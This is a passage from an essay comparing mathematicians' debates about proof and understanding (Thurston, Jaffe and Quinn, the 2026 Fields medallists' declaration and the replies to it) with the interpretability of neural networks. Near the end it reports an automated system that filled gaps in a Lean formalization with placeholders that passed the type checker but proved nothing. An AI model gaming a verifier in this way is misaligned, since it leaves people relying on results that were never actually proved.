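Familiarity is a weaker answer to the objection about discovery, because people can only get used to a pattern after someone has noticed it. Familiarity may even worsen the bias. Now that Fourier spikes are well known, researchers routinely check number embeddings for them, so they are more likely to find waves than an equally important pattern they aren't looking for.

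### Can a community understand what its members don't?

Another reply is that no single person has to understand everything. Thurston argues that mathematical knowledge exists mainly in the minds and relationships of the people who work on a topic, and that written documents only support it. Park similarly describes a proof as a product and understanding as a capacity that a community must maintain by training people. Park notes that even if we filmed every operation ever performed, nobody would attempt open-heart surgery after only watching the films.

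Thurston's best evidence comes from his own career. As a young mathematician, he quickly proved several major theorems about foliations, a topic in geometry, and published the most important ones in the conventional style. Within a couple of years, other mathematicians were leaving the field and advising students not to enter it, although Thurston did not think they had run out of questions. By the 1990s, the theorems were still in print, but he believed that few people understood the subject as well as specialists had at its peak.

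Thurston took a different approach to his next subject, the geometry of three-dimensional spaces. He tried to share how he thought about it and sent notes to about 1,200 people, many of whom worked through them in seminars. *W. P. Thurston and French mathematics* (2019) reports that a school of mathematicians who shared his geometric vision gradually grew. This comparison is limited because it covers only two subjects, which also differed in other ways. But the foliation papers show that an exact written record can survive while much of the understanding behind it disappears.

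In *Response to comments on “Theoretical mathematics”*, Jaffe and Quinn disagreed with Thurston about the role of written proofs. Thurston's essay was a response to an earlier article in which they had criticized speculative mathematics. They argued that informal understanding is enough to appreciate a subject but usually not to use or develop it. Most mathematicians don't work alongside the leading experts, and later generations can't ask them questions, so both depend on what the experts wrote down.

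Thurston pointed out that experts came to believe Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem from its main ideas, long before anyone could check the details. Jaffe and Quinn replied that the details were still inconclusive in December 1993. The proof did have a gap, which Wiles later repaired with Richard Taylor. The experts were right that the approach could work, but finding the gap required checking the written details.

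Researchers who study neural networks face the same two risks. A formula that nobody can use may end up like the foliation papers. And researchers who agree that a network "uses a circle" may miss a gap in their understanding, as happened when people took circular embeddings as a sign of the Clock algorithm.

Community understanding also doesn't extend to people outside the community, a limit that neither Thurston nor Park removes. A patient can reasonably trust surgeons without knowing any surgery. Similarly, if a few hundred specialists understand part of a language model, everyone else has a reason to rely on them but still doesn't understand that part. This could be enough for many purposes, provided outsiders have some way to tell whether the specialists are right.

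### The same dispute about proofs

Mathematicians have argued for decades about the difference between knowing that a proof is correct and understanding it, and computers have made that difference hard to ignore. Appel and Haken's proof that four colours are enough for any map was controversial because it relied on a massive computation. Thurston thought people objected because they wanted to understand why the theorem is true, which a long computation didn't help them do, and that the controversy had little to do with doubts about whether the proof was correct.

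Modular addition is a close parallel. Checking every pair of numbers proves that the network adds correctly but doesn't explain how. People wanted the Fourier formula because it does explain this. Unlike a mathematician who follows a proof and so knows that the theorem is true, someone who follows the Fourier formula still needs measurements to know how closely the network matches it.

Thurston's essay gives one view among several. *Mathematical Illustration* (2026) notes that people who quote it often forget he was defending his own work, which Jaffe and Quinn had used as an example of intuitive mathematics without complete proofs. Gila Hanna and Brendan Larvor, in *As Thurston Says*, compare his view with those of equally distinguished mathematicians who use digital technology and describe mathematical practice very differently.

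The question became urgent in 2026, when AI systems began to solve major open problems. On 11 September, Terence Tao and 24 other Fields Medalists published the declaration *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They argue that the real goal is conceptual understanding, and that solving problems is only a proxy for it. Solving a famous problem used to be a good proxy because it required new ideas, which other mathematicians then spent years simplifying and teaching. AI companies can now produce solutions faster than people can absorb them. The signatories warn that if nobody does this slower work, people will never fully understand the ideas.

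The strongest argument for this position is that people can't separate usefulness from understanding. Cohn (2026) argues in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* that people who lack understanding can't work out what they need to know, so they ask the wrong question and a correct answer doesn't help them. Cohn's example of a solution without understanding is Shinichi Mochizuki's purported proof of the ABC conjecture. Even if the proof is valid, other mathematicians have not been able to understand it fully, so it has had much less impact than it might have. Cohn adds that nobody can absorb deep understanding passively, however good the teacher or the text. If that is right, even a perfectly written formula for a network is only a starting point for its readers.

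Tim Gowers, also a Fields medallist, agrees with much of the declaration but objects to treating understanding as the one right goal (*Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, 2026). Some mathematicians want above all to solve problems and value understanding as a means to that end, while for others it is the reverse. Gowers thinks mathematics has benefited from having both. Interpretability researchers are divided in much the same way, and partial understanding may be enough for those who have turned to practical problems.

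Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, makes the most direct case against the declaration in *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). Nguyen accepts that the value of mathematics lies in understanding but argues that what counts as understanding changes. No one person can fully understand the proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which takes up thousands of pages, and mathematicians routinely use theorems whose proofs they haven't fully understood. Nguyen sees building on computer-verified proofs as an extension of this practice. Nguyen also calls understanding a luxury in some sense, since truths can be useful before anyone understands them.

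In the other response, Levent Doğan agrees that understanding matters more than results but points out that universities have rewarded published results for decades. Sanderson (2026), who makes popular videos about mathematics, suggests giving academic credit for new "motivated explanations" as well as for proofs. Interpretability has a similar problem, because a researcher can report a high share of explained variance, a proxy for understanding, without showing that anyone can now predict something they couldn't before.

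Park describes two attempts to formalize an AI system's disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. In one, an automated system needed number theory missing from Lean's libraries and filled the gap with placeholders that passed the type checker but proved nothing. People had to understand the subject to see the problem. In the other, a team completed a formalization by stating the two deepest results as unproven assumptions. This is closer to what Nguyen has in mind, because anyone who relies on the result can see what they are taking on trust.

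If AI systems start to produce long, exact network descriptions that nobody can follow, researchers will face the same choice. They could use a verified description to guarantee a property without understanding how the network achieves it. This would be valuable, especially for a safety property that has to hold on every input. But someone would still have to choose which property to verify, and a person who doesn't understand the network may choose the wrong one.
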